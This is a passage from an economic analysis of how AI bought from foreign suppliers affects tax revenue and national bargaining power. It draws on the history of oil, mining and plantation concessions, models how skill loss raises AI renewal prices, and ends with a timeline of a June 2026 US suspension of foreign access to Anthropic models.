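If AI is cheap, the government could in principle cover the whole cost from the owners' gain and still leave them better off. But if AI is expensive, most of the gap would remain even if the government took the owners' entire gain, because the rest of the saving goes to the supplier. The supplier's share therefore matters as much for the welfare state as for national income. These figures are for the case where all the displaced workers stay out of work. If half of them soon find jobs at their old pay, the cost to the budget at a fee of 30 drops from 33.5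 to about 15.

In countries without much unemployment insurance, job losses strain the budget less because families absorb the lost income. Governments there may still face demands for public jobs or food subsidies, and they have less revenue to meet them.

### Forecasts and the record so far

Moody's, the credit rating agency, warned in February 2026 that falling revenue from labour taxes could cancel out or exceed the other tax gains from AI. According to Bove's *Before AI gains materialize* (2026), Moody's also expects governments to spend heavily on electricity grids, digital networks and support for workers before higher productivity pays for any of it. But it said digital tools could help authorities in countries with weak enforcement collect additional revenue worth up to 1.3 percent of GDP. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, discussed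 AI's potential impact on the labour share and tax receipts in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026).

Ieong and colleagues simulated six scenarios over ten years for an average OECD country. Cumulative tax revenue stays roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and falls by up to 15 percent in the least favourable. When they include modest support for displaced workers, the worst result is a 28 percent decline. They don't offer these figures as predictions. According to the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*, the mildest scenario has AI displacing 12 percent of workers, with domestic companies and consumers keeping most of the gains. A country that buys its AI abroad at a high price can't count on keeping most of the gains at home.

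ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, considers fears of falling tax revenue exaggerated. It calculates that US tax revenue would fall below the previous year's $4.7 trillion only if labour's share of income dropped from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year. Even then, economic growth would bring revenue back above that level a year later. Over the past 73 years, the labour share has declined by only about 0.1 percent a year.

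The historical comparison is a good reason not to assume a sudden collapse. But last year's revenue is too low a benchmark, because the cost of pensions and health care also grows. With a stable labour share, revenue would have reached $4.9 trillion, so the government in this calculation collects about 4 percent less than it could have expected. The United States also has the largest AI suppliers, so it can tax much of the profit that replaces American wages. A country that imports AI may lose both the wages and the profits that replace them.

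All of these are projections, and no measurement of revenue already lost to AI has emerged. Average tax revenue in OECD countries reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024. Personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 countries, and social contributions grew relative to GDP in 26 (OECD, 2025). This is only partly reassuring, since governments had raised effective tax rates on labour, and AI in 2024 could do much less than it can now. If anything, these governments now depend more on the tax base that AI threatens.

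### Ireland's corporate tax receipts

Ireland looks like a counterexample to the claim that foreign ownership deprives a government of revenue. Sectors dominated by multinationals produced 50.4 percent of its value added in 2025, according to the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026), and a net €171.7 billion of multinational profit left the country. Residents' income, as measured by modified GNI, was little more than half of GDP. Yet Ireland collected almost €33 billion in corporation tax that year, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That is about 10 percent of modified GNI and nearly a quarter of the €137 billion in total tax receipts reported by The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026).

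Ireland's corporate tax receipts kept growing in 2026. By September, the Department of Finance expected them to beat its projection of €35.3 billion by a wide margin, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026). In November alone, the state collected a record €10.8 billion. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links the record to strong earnings in the technology sector and to the top-up tax, which raises the effective rate on large companies to 15 percent.

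Multinationals book a large part of their profits in Ireland, and many hold intellectual property there and sell to customers in other countries from Irish subsidiaries. Ireland taxes those subsidiaries whoever owns them, so the government collects its share before the rest of the profit leaves the country. Ireland's ratio of tax revenue to GDP understates how much this matters. The ratio was 6 percentage points lower in 2024 than in 2010, largely because profits belonging to foreigners had inflated GDP.

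Most countries can't copy Ireland. Suppose the AI supplier in the example booked its profit in the customer's country. With a fee of 30 and costs of 5, a 15 percent tax on its profit would bring in 3.75, but the government has lost 13.5. To make up that loss, it would have to tax the supplier's profits from nearly four such customers for every one at home. Ireland can do that because it has few residents and its multinationals have customers all over the world. A country with ten times Ireland's national income would need to attract ten times as much profit for the same relief, and profit booked in one country can't also be booked in another. A newcomer could offer a lower tax rate, but Ireland or another rival could then cut its own. Hosting data centres brings in little of that profit, and some governments also grant them tax holidays.

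Ireland also depends on very few companies for its corporation tax. The ten largest corporate groups paid 59 percent of it in 2024, up from 32 percent in 2008, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the country's budget watchdog. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, estimates that three groups paid 46 percent, or about €13 billion, and that two technology companies accounted for almost €11 billion of that. The estimates are rough because the companies don't publish accounts for all their subsidiaries. Large American multinationals pay about three-quarters of all Irish corporation tax, according to the Irish Examiner's *Changes could leave Ireland 'even more reliant' on corporation tax*.

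The Irish government can set its tax rate, but it has little control over how much revenue that rate raises. Cronin points out that a change in US tax or trade policy could lead these groups to move profits elsewhere. Their heavy investment in AI adds to the uncertainty, because it could greatly increase Irish receipts or prove a costly mistake.

In June 2026, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council forecast a budget surplus of €8.7 billion for the year. The Department of Finance regards about €20 billion of the expected corporation tax as a windfall. Without it, the budget would have a deficit of €11.3 billion, or about 3 percent of modified GNI, at a time of record employment. The council wants the government to save more of the windfall, but under current plans the government will save only one euro in every six it collects in corporation tax and spend the rest.

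## How countries bargained with foreign owners of mines, oil and plantations

The host government of a foreign-owned copper mine is in a stronger position than Ireland's government, which can't stop a technology company from booking its profits in another country, because the mine's owner can't move the ore. For much of the twentieth century, foreign companies produced most of the oil, metal and fruit that many poorer countries exported, and host governments kept pressing them for a larger share of the proceeds. Several governments succeeded, but others pressed at the wrong moment and lost most of what they had.

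### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon explained the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and his theory became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises how it works. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, and it has skills that the host lacks, so the host must offer generous terms. Once the company has built its mine or sunk its wells, the host can use them as leverage. Meanwhile, local people learn the business. The government then asks for higher taxes and, in the extreme case, takes the whole operation.

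Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and 20 a year to run, and brings in 60 a year, which leaves 40. The company needs 15 of that to recover its investment with a normal return, so before it builds, the host country can ask for at most 25 a year. Once the mine is built, the company can't recover the 100 by leaving. It does better to stay as long as it covers its running costs, so the host can now ask for nearly 40 a year.

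Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* models a host country that may gain in the short term from seizing an investment but has a long-term interest in good relations with investors. In the example, the host gains the last 15 a year from this mine but gives up 25 a year from each further mine that investors no longer build. A government that expects no further mines, or expects to lose office soon, has less reason to leave the mine in foreign hands.

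The theory fits mines and oil wells better than factories. Eden and colleagues cite several studies in which manufacturers kept their bargaining power, particularly in high-technology industries, because their investments were smaller and easier to move and their knowledge was harder to copy. In the Mexican car industry, bargaining power even shifted from the government to the foreign carmakers. The government was strongest before the carmakers arrived, when they badly wanted access to Mexican buyers. It lost that advantage once local suppliers and dealers depended on the carmakers and Mexico was hoping for more of their technology.

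### Iranian oil, 1901 to 1954

In May 1901 the shah of Persia, who was short of cash, gave the English investor William Knox D'Arcy the exclusive right to look for oil in most of the country for sixty years. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran*, D'Arcy paid £20,000 in cash and the same in shares, and promised 16 percent of annual net profits. The share was small, but D'Arcy was also unlikely to find oil. By 1904 the venture was close to collapse, and a larger company rescued it before the drillers struck oil in 1908. In 1914 the British government bought 51 percent of D'Arcy's successor, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (today's BP), to secure fuel for its navy.

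A share of profits is worth little to a host country that can't check the company's accounts. When the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated Persia's share, it excluded the profits of its foreign subsidiaries and deducted the discount it gave the Royal Navy. In 1931 the company's profits fell by 36 percent, but the payment due to Persia fell by 76 percent, to about £307,000. Reza Shah, Persia's new ruler, had the file on the negotiations thrown into a stove and cancelled the concession in November 1932.

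The company settled, as Vernon's theory would predict. It had wells, pipelines and a refinery that it couldn't move, and within six months it agreed to replace the profit share with four gold shillings per ton of oil plus 20 percent of its larger dividends. It also gave up about 80 percent of the concession's area. The company's chairman felt that "we had been pretty well plucked." Under the new formula, the payment for 1931 was £1.34 million, more than four times the sum that had started the dispute. The government's revenue per barrel averaged 12.3 US cents from 1913 to 1932 and 21.5 cents from 1933 to 1951.

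But in return, the shah agreed in 1933 to extend the concession from 1961 to 1993. This was valuable to the company. According to a document in Qatar Digital Library's *File 82/34 II (F 94) APOC Concession*, D'Arcy's terms required it to hand over its buildings and equipment to the state, free of charge, when the concession expired.

The fixed royalty protected Iran when the oil price fell, but didn't rise when the price did. From 1945 to 1947, the company paid Iran just under £20 million and the British government £48 million in tax. Iranians also accused the company of discriminating against its Iranian employees. In *Oil Nationalization and Managerial Response*, Abdelrehim, Maltby and Toms examine both this charge and the division of profits. In 1949 the company agreed to raise that year's payment from £13.5 million to £22.9 million, but Iran's parliament never approved the deal. In March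 1951 it voted to nationalise the industry, and Mohammad Mosaddeq, who had led the campaign, became prime minister the following month.

Iran now held the wells and the refinery, so by Vernon's logic its bargaining position should have been at its strongest. But its production fell from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, while world production rose by more than three times Iran's former output. Mosaddeq's advisers had believed that Western economies couldn't manage without Iranian oil, and they were badly informed about how much capacity Iran's neighbours had added since the war.

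Iran's wells were of little use without tankers and customers. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a US Senate subcommittee's report, describes how BP threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and how it won a case in Aden over a cargo on the tanker *Rose Mary*. The other large oil companies had their own concessions to protect, and buying nationalised oil would have set a dangerous precedent, so they supplied Europe from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait instead. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, concluded that only BP and these other large companies had enough tankers to move Iran's oil in volume.

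In February 1953 Britain and the United States offered to let Iranians run the oil industry if Iran paid compensation and signed a long-term sales contract with a group of foreign companies. Mosaddeq refused. J. H. Bamberg, in a history of BP quoted by Encyclopaedia Iranica, calls the refusal a great mistake because Mosaddeq had already won every concession he was going to get. The American diplomat George McGhee, who spent about eighty hours in talks with Mosaddeq, thought no Iranian leader could have signed, because the public would have suspected bribery whatever the terms. If McGhee was right, Mosaddeq could not settle because of the same public anger that had given him his mandate.

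A coup supported by Britain and the United States overthrew Mosaddeq in August 1953. The following year a consortium took over the production and sale of Iranian oil. BP held 40 percent, five large American companies together held another 40 percent, and Shell and a French company held the rest. Iran kept formal ownership of the oil and received half the profits. Venezuela had already secured a half share without any interruption to its exports.

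### Equal shares in Venezuela and Saudi Arabia

In 1943 Venezuela took advantage of the war to win better terms from foreign oil companies. The United States needed Venezuelan oil and feared that Venezuela would nationalise its oil industry, as Mexico had in 1938, so the US government pressed the companies to compromise. A new law raised the royalty to one-sixth of output, from roughly a tenth under many older contracts, and made the companies pay income tax as well. In return they got secure titles for forty years. A 1948 law required the companies to make up the difference if the government's total take came to less than half the profits.

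Other governments could easily understand this formula and demand it too. Venezuela encouraged them to do so and sent a delegation to the Middle East in 1949, partly because cheap Arabian oil threatened its own sales. Iran's negotiators were already citing the Venezuelan terms. Anglo-Iranian (as the company was by then called) replied that Venezuela taxed only profits earned in Venezuela, whereas Iran was claiming a share of profits earned worldwide. Its chairman suggested putting the Iranian business into a separate subsidiary and splitting that subsidiary's profits equally, but the 1949 agreement only raised the old payments.

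Saudi Arabia had begun from a much weaker position than Venezuela. In 1933 it gave Standard Oil of California an exclusive sixty-year concession, and it later enlarged the area to 444,000 square miles. When the Second World War cut off oil royalties and income from pilgrims, King Ibn Saud had to ask the company for money, which left him in no position to threaten it. The company advanced him almost $3 million in 1940, and in January 1941 he demanded another $6 million. The company asked Washington for help, and from 1941 to 1943 Britain, which was itself receiving American aid, paid the king about $34 million.

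By 1950 the Saudi king had a profitable oil industry on his territory and knew that Venezuela was getting half the profits from its own. Aramco, owned by four American oil firms, now held the Saudi concession, and in December it agreed to an equal division of profits. American tax law made this easy to accept because Aramco could subtract Saudi income tax from its US tax. Suppose Aramco earned 100, paid Saudi Arabia a royalty of 20, and owed 50 percent US tax on the remaining 80. Saudi Arabia would receive 20, the US Treasury 40 and Aramco 40. If Saudi Arabia then added an income tax of 30, it would receive 50, the Treasury would receive 10, and Aramco would still keep 40. Aramco's actual US tax bill fell from about $50 million in 1950 to about $6 million in 1951. The US government accepted the loss because it wanted a stable Saudi Arabia.

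The Saudi agreement made the Iranian one look stingy, and Iran's prime minister withdrew it from parliament that same month.

Host governments gained more once they acted together. Venezuela, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, but it achieved little for ten years. Then in 1970 Libya singled out Occidental, an independent company that had almost no other source of foreign oil, and cut its permitted output until it accepted a higher price and tax rate. The other companies in Libya soon had to do the same, and the Persian Gulf states demanded improvements too. An EBSCO reference article lists the OPEC governments' drive for part-ownership or nationalisation as one cause of the oil price rises of the early 1970s. Oil buyers could no longer punish one exporter by turning to its neighbours, because the neighbours were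 making the same demands.

### Copper in Chile

Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, opened Chile's large copper mines in the early twentieth century. Chile took about a tenth of their profits in tax in the 1920s and well over half by the early 1950s. The companies paid because the mines were rich and could not be moved, but they became reluctant to invest more. In 1955 Chile offered them lower tax rates if they expanded production.

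The political scientist Theodore Moran describes the Chilean state as climbing a learning curve. At first it had few people who understood the copper industry, and it could only raise taxes and wait to see what the companies did. In 1952 its central bank took over copper sales, hoping for a better price. When demand weakened, it was left with unsold stocks and learned how much the companies' ties to their customers were worth. After 1955 a specialised copper department began to monitor costs and prices. Chilean engineers and managers replaced Americans at the mines, until running the mines without their foreign owners no longer seemed reckless.

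The Chilean state bought 51 percent of Kennecott's El Teniente mine in 1967 and agreed to buy the same share of Anaconda's main mines in 1969. On 11 July 1971 Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the rest. President Salvador Allende then deducted past "excess profits" from the amount owed, which left no compensation for the largest mines.

Kennecott had prepared for this. It lent the money from its 1967 sale back to the mine under a Chilean state guarantee, insured the sum with the US government, and sold long-term contracts for the mine's copper to customers in Europe and Asia. Foreign creditors and customers would therefore suffer if Chile refused to pay. Eden and colleagues report Moran's finding that Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, was left with nothing. (The military government that overthrew Allende in 1973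 later agreed to compensate Anaconda as well.)

Kennecott also went to European courts to claim shipments of Chilean copper, much as BP had pursued Iranian oil. This disrupted sales but didn't stop them, since Chile could run the mines itself and had buyers outside the United States. Even the military government kept the mines under state ownership. The nationalised industry had serious problems with strikes, departing specialists and a lack of American credit, so the early 1970s are poor evidence that seizure brings quick benefits. But unlike Iran, Chile never had to invite the companies back to run the industry it had nationalised.

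### Diamonds in Botswana and oil in Norway

Botswana became independent in 1966 as one of the poorest countries in the world. De Beers, which controlled most of the world's diamond trade, found a large deposit there the next year and formed a joint company in which the state held 15 percent. The state raised its share to 50 percent in 1975, when De Beers wanted to develop more deposits. Including taxes and royalties, the government receives about four-fifths of the joint company's profit.

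De Beers had an unusual reason to keep Botswana happy. It kept the world diamond price high by controlling supply, and a large producer selling on its own could have destroyed that control. Botswana needed a buyer that could keep prices high, so it never tried to take over the mines completely and instead bargained for more of the business beyond mining. De Beers moved its international sales from London to Gaborone in 2013, and a state trading company began to sell part of the output independently.

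An agreement signed in February 2025 raised the share of output going to Botswana's state diamond trader from 25 to 30 percent, with a rise to 40 percent after five years, and extended the mining licences from 2029 to 2054. The terms are the best Botswana has had, but the country's economy was shrinking when it signed, and a larger share of the diamonds can't make up for the demand lost to laboratory-grown stones.

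Norway dealt with foreign investors in hydropower long before it had oil. Under its concession law of 1909, private companies could get a licence to develop a waterfall for 60 to 80 years, after which the waterfall and the power station went to the state without compensation. D'Arcy's concession in Iran contained much the same clause, but Iran, unlike Norway, gave up the early handover to get money sooner.

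When the American company Phillips asked in 1962 for exclusive rights to Norway's continental shelf, the government refused. It divided the shelf into blocks and in 1965 awarded 22 licences to competing groups. The government had little oil expertise at first, so it hired people who had some, including Farouk al-Kasim, a geologist who had worked for the foreign oil consortium in Iraq. After a major discovery in 1969, the government founded a state oil company in 1972 and reserved a large share of new licences for that company.

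Norway charged oil companies a royalty of about 10 percent and ordinary company tax under its early licences. In 1975, after the oil price had quadrupled, it added a special tax of 25 percent to a company tax of about 51 percent. The companies protested but stayed. The combined tax rate is now 78 percent.

Companies still invest at such a rate because the tax falls mainly on rent. In a simplified version, a company spends 100 on a field that later brings in 130, and may deduct the whole 100 at once against other income taxed at 78 percent. The deduction saves it 78 in tax, so it puts up only 22 itself. It then keeps 22 percent of the 130, or 28.6. It has earned 30 percent on its money, as it would have without the tax, and the state has in effect bought 78 percent of the project. The real system closely approximates this. A royalty on output doesn't protect the company in this way, because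 the company owes it even on a field that barely covers its costs.

### Jamaica's bauxite levy

In the early 1970s Jamaica was one of the largest producers of bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made. North American aluminium companies mined it and sold it to their own refineries, so they could set a low price for the ore and show little taxable profit in Jamaica. In 1974 Prime Minister Michael Manley's government introduced a levy on bauxite, set at 7.5 percent of the price of the finished aluminium made from it. The companies couldn't reduce the levy by underpricing the ore, because it was based on the published price of aluminium, which they couldn't adjust.

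Jamaica's bauxite revenue rose from less than $30 million a year to more than $150 million. But bauxite output fell from about 15 million tonnes in 1974 to about 10 million in 1976 and roughly 6 million by the mid-1980s. A world recession and strikes explain part of the early drop. The companies also moved their purchases and new investment to Australia, Guinea and Brazil.

Jamaica helped to found the International Bauxite Association in 1974, hoping that the other producers would impose levies like its own. Australia, the largest producer, joined but did not match Jamaica's levy, and Brazil stayed out. An aluminium company could therefore escape much of the levy by expanding elsewhere.

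The levy was still profitable for years. If revenue per tonne rises sixfold and output falls by a third, total revenue is four times what it was. The damage came later, as the companies built mines and refineries in other countries. Jamaica set up a fund to invest the proceeds but used much of the money for ordinary spending, and by 1977 it was borrowing from the IMF. It later lowered the levy to win back production.

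### Plantation workers and rubber collectors

Government revenue is a poor measure of how these companies' workers lived. The best evidence that a foreign owner can raise local living standards comes from the United Fruit Company, which grew bananas across Central America and became notorious for its political influence there. Between 1899 and 1984, it held about 9 percent of Costa Rica's land and was the only employer on that land.

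*Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020) compares households on either side of the company's border. Most of the border is useless for this comparison because companies choose good land. But a 1904 decree settled a dispute over one stretch, then almost uninhabited, by drawing the border roughly along a river. The line left the river in places to avoid splitting existing plots. Elevation, slope and temperature were the same on both sides, so any sharp difference between households there should come from the company.

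The economists used four censuses covering almost 8,800 households within 5 kilometres of the line. They counted a household as poor if it had at least one unmet basic need in housing, sanitation, education or consumption. In 1973, when the company was still operating, households on its former concession were 29 percent less likely to be poor than those outside. By 2011, 27 years after it left, just over half of that gap had closed. Across all four censuses, the poverty rate averaged 48 percent and was 12.4 percentage points lower on the company's side than outside. They found no such difference at fake borders drawn 2 kilometres away.

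The company's records suggest why. It spent 23 percent more per pupil than the government did between 1947 and 1963, and it ran some of the best hospitals in the country. Its early managers had trouble keeping workers, who could leave to earn good wages picking coffee during the harvest. A 1925 company report argued for schools, gardens and entertainment to keep them, saying "we must take an interest in our people." Places where workers had better alternatives in 1973 had less poverty decades later. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022), the published version of the study, also finds that the company invested more where workers were more mobile.

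The 2020 version also models the whole economy. In that model, the company raised Costa Rica's welfare by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the comparison at the border, and neither shows what Costa Rica could have gained from a better contract. The good hospitals were mainly for employees and their families, and about five thousand workers had died building the railway that made the plantations possible.

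The rubber concessions of the Congo Free State were far worse. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the territory as his personal colony, and in 1892 he gave two private companies the rights to the rubber in two large river basins. The state was to receive 2 percent of their profits, and Leopold was the majority shareholder. Men had to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area meant ten days in the forest. Armed guards imprisoned, tortured or killed those who fell short, and replaced village chiefs who resisted. The companies left in 1906, when the rubber was nearly gone and criticism in Europe was growing.

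Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, used the same kind of border comparison with household surveys from 2007 and 2014. A century after the companies left, people just inside the old borders had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average was 5.1. They also had about a quarter less wealth, and their children were shorter for their age. People whose families came from villages inside the concession reported fewer public services from their chiefs and were 35 percentage points less likely to say their chief had been elected. But they trusted others more and were more willing to share their income, perhaps because they couldn't rely on their chiefs.

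River basins might differ from the land around them for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison for Congo's other major basins and found smaller differences in most of them. They also found no sign that missionaries or later colonial governments had favoured one side of the border.

Bananas need roads, ports and a permanent workforce, whereas wild rubber needed almost nothing except labour. United Fruit had to persuade people to stay, while the rubber companies in the Congo could force them to and punished chiefs who let people leave. This fits Méndez and Van Patten's conclusion about mobility, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much was due to mobility alone. The Congo was also extreme even among colonies. It shows what a foreign owner may do when its workers can neither leave nor appeal to a government, but most countries that host a foreign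 mine are not in that situation.

### What the successful hosts had in common

| Case | Host's terms before | Host's terms after | What the company could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1932–33 | 16% of net profits | Royalty per ton plus 20% of larger dividends | Little oil elsewhere |
| Iran, 1951–54 | Royalty per ton plus 20% of larger dividends | Almost nothing, then half the profits | Oil in Kuwait and Iraq, tankers, courts |
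| Venezuela, 1943–48 | Royalty of about a tenth of output | At least half the profits | Little during the war |
| Saudi Arabia, 1950 | Royalty per ton | Half the profits | US tax credit that covered the cost |
| Chile, 1920s–1971 | About a tenth of profits | Over half by the 1950s, then full ownership | For Kennecott, foreign creditors and courts |
| Botswana, 1975 | 15% of the shares | 50% of the shares | Few deposits as rich |
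| Norway, 1975 | About 51% tax plus royalty | About 76% tax plus royalty | Fields in less stable countries |
| Jamaica, 1974 | Under $30 million a year | Over $150 million a year | Bauxite in Australia, Guinea and Brazil |

All these governments bargained over an asset that its owner couldn't take away. That let them demand more, but it wasn't enough by itself. Iran's oil wells still couldn't be moved in 1951, just as in 1933, but by then the company had other oil and could keep Iran's from reaching buyers.

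Skill and information also helped, though less visibly. Persia lost money for years because it couldn't verify what the company counted as profit. Jamaica avoided this problem by using a published price, and Norway by hiring people who knew the industry. Chile needed decades to train engineers who could run its mines, but those engineers made its threat to take over credible.

Governments had more bargaining power when companies competed for their resources. Norway could refuse Phillips because other companies wanted access to the same shelf, whereas Iran faced a handful of companies that all had concessions to defend. Host governments could also gain power by acting together, which took away the companies' alternatives. OPEC managed this in the 1970s, when demand was strong and its members produced much of the world's traded oil. The bauxite producers failed because their largest member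 preferred to sell more ore. Central American governments had partial success with a joint export tax on bananas, which contributed to United Fruit's losses in the 1970s and to its decision to stop growing bananas in Costa Rica.

Timing explains some of the successes too. Venezuela bargained during a world war, and Norway and Jamaica raised their taxes when commodity prices were unusually high. The famous cases are also the dramatic ones, so relying on them may lead us to overestimate how often host countries win. Many governments never reopened a bad contract, and historians have had little reason to write about them.

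Restraint in spending is the easiest condition to overlook, because it matters most before a dispute begins. A government that needs next month's royalty to pay its soldiers and teachers can't afford to stop production. The shah in 1901 and Ibn Saud in 1941 bargained while short of cash, and Mosaddeq's government had to survive two years with hardly any oil revenue. Botswana built up large foreign reserves from its diamonds, and Norway saves most of its oil revenue in a fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Both could negotiate for months rather than sign whatever the company offered.

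## Bargaining power when the foreign asset can be withdrawn

Botswana and Norway could negotiate for months partly because their diamond and oil deposits could not be moved. A country whose firms rent AI from abroad has no such asset. If talks break down, the supplier can withdraw the model from firms that have reorganised their work around it.

### An ore body and an AI model

Most of the conditions that helped governments bargain with mining and oil companies are missing or reversed when the foreign asset is an AI model.

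| | Mine or oil field | AI bought as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the asset | Under the host country's soil | On servers the supplier controls, often abroad |
| Sunk costs | The owner's, in the host country | The supplier's, spread over all its customers, and the users', in reorganised work |
| Storage | Buyers and sellers can stockpile | Nobody can store next year's AI work |
| Speed of a cut-off | Months or years | Hours |
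| Expertise | Local staff learn to run the mine | The supplier knows how to build the model, and local staff may lose skills |

Bargaining power depends most on where the asset is located. A government can gain a copper mine by seizing it, but if it seizes a foreign company's data centre, it gets the machines, probably without a working model and certainly without the improved one due a few months later.

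Sunk costs can also weaken the AI supplier's bargaining position, because once it has paid to train a model, it gains from any fee above the cost of running that model. Suppose that of the 5 the supplier needs from the accounting firm in the earlier example, 4 goes toward training costs and only 1 covers the cost of serving the firm. If the choice is between a fee of 2 and no fee, the supplier should take the 2, just as a mine's owner stays as long as the mine covers its running costs. But unlike the mine's owner, whose investment is sunk in one country, the AI supplier can recover its training costs from customers everywhere, so losing one country costs it only that country's fees. It also has a reason to refuse a discount it could afford, because other countries would ask for the same terms.

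How long each side can hold out depends partly on whether the good or service can be stored and how soon it is needed. A copper importer can draw on its stocks while it looks for another seller. A firm that loses access to an AI can keep the software the AI has already written, but it can't stockpile daily work such as bookkeeping.

Expertise changes more slowly. Chilean engineers learned to run copper mines by working in them, and their knowledge eventually made nationalisation practical. A bookkeeper who checks accounts prepared by an AI gets better at checking but doesn't learn to train a model, and after some years she may no longer be able to do the accounts without one.

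### The obsolescing bargain in reverse

In Vernon's theory, a host country starts with little bargaining power and gains more once the foreign company has committed its investment. A country that uses foreign AI may instead start out strong, because suppliers want its customers and its own people can still do the work. It would then lose power as firms let those people go, much as the Mexican government did once its economy depended on foreign carmakers.

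This is still a forecast, because generative AI has been in wide use only since late 2022, too short a time for a profession to die out. The drop in jobs for young Americans in exposed occupations fits the theory, since today's beginners would have been the experts of the 2030s. The steep fall in AI prices has so far counted against it, because customers have become more dependent on AI while paying much less for a given quality.

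### How skill loss can raise the renewal price

Levy Yeyati turns the argument into a model with two dates, one when firms first hand work to AI and one when they renew their contracts. All firms in a sector draw on a common pool of skill. The pool at renewal, *H₁*, depends on the initial pool, *H₀*, and on how much of the sector's work people do in the meantime, *L₀*:

*H₁ = (1 − δ)H₀ + χL₀*

Here *δ* is the fraction of skill that fades between contracts, and *χ* is how much new skill an hour of human work creates, through apprenticeships for example. The renewal price, leaving out taxes, is

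*P₁ = ζ × w/h(H₁) + (1 − ζ) × c*

where *ζ* is the supplier share, *w* the hourly wage, *h(H₁)* the work that a person gets done in an hour, and *c* the supplier's own cost. The ratio *w/h* is therefore the cost of having people do the work. When skill fades, *h* falls, human work becomes more expensive, and the supplier can ask for more even though its own costs haven't changed.

In the accounting example, human work costs 50, the supplier's cost is 5 and its share is 5/9, which gives the familiar fee of 30. Now suppose the pool of skill starts at 100 and a fifth of it fades during each contract. If people did all the work, they would replace the 20 that fades. Instead, the whole profession hands three-quarters of its work to AI, so people replace only 5. If output per hour is proportional to skill and wages stay the same, repeating the calculation over several renewals gives these results:

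| | First contract | First renewal | Second renewal | Third renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of skill | 100 | 85 | 73 | 63 |
| Cost of human work | 50 | 58.8 | 68.5 | 78.9 |
| AI fee | 30 | 34.9 | 40.3 | 46.0 |
| Apparent saving from AI | 20 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 32.8 |

The last row shows why a firm might not notice the problem. Its fee has risen by half, yet AI looks like a better deal at every renewal because the cost of the human alternative has risen faster. By the third renewal, the firm is paying almost as much for AI as it once paid its staff.

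Lower costs for the supplier wouldn't help much. If its cost fell from 5 to 1 before the first renewal, the fee would still rise, to 33.1.

No firm has a reason to act on its own to prevent this, even though firms in the model correctly foresee the higher price. If one of 1,000 identical accounting firms keeps all its staff for the first contract, it gives up a saving of 20 a year and lowers the next fee by only about 0.006. If all 1,000 waited one contract before adopting AI, each would also give up 20 a year, but would then save 4.9 a year in the next contract, 5.4 in the one after that, and so on. Ignoring interest, they would come out ahead by the fourth renewal. That return is slow enough that delaying AI across a whole profession is hard to justify on these numbers. Keeping up some training might achieve part of the effect for much less.

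National statistics might not show the change either. In Levy Yeyati's main model, firms spend a fixed share of their revenue on AI, so they buy less when the price rises. At the first renewal, the import bill would stay the same but would pay for 14 percent less work, and more of it would be rent.

The result assumes that wages stay constant, since human work becomes more expensive only if skill falls faster than wages. If displaced bookkeepers accept 15 percent less pay while skill falls by 15 percent, the fee stays at 30. Suppliers may also compete for customers they expect to keep by offering large discounts on the first contract. Such a discount gives customers part of the later rent in advance, though the firms that receive it may not be the ones that pay the higher renewal price. Nobody has measured how fast skill fades in any profession that uses AI, and the loss of one-fifth per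 contract used here is an invented figure.

### When a rival's price is the limit

Levy Yeyati also gives the condition under which none of this matters for the price. If *P̂* is what a rival charges, including the cost of moving to it, the customer pays whichever is lower:

*price = min(P₁, P̂)*

Suppose a rival offers the same service for 25, and switching would cost the firm another 6 a year when spread over the contract. The supplier can then charge at most 31. The fee rises slightly to 31 at the first renewal and stays there, even if the last bookkeeper retires.

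The cost of switching therefore matters as much as the number of suppliers. If the firm has built so much around one company's AI that moving would cost 20 a year instead of 6, the limit is 45, and skill loss drives the price up through two renewals before the rival's offer stops it. The limit also depends on the rival keeping its own price down. Two or three companies with the same dependent customers might all raise their prices.

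An open-weight model can also serve as the rival supplier. But a rival protects a customer only if it is allowed to sell, and that was in doubt for part of June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version.

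| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders discuss access to American AI at their summit in Evian, France |
| 26 June | The US government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
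| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

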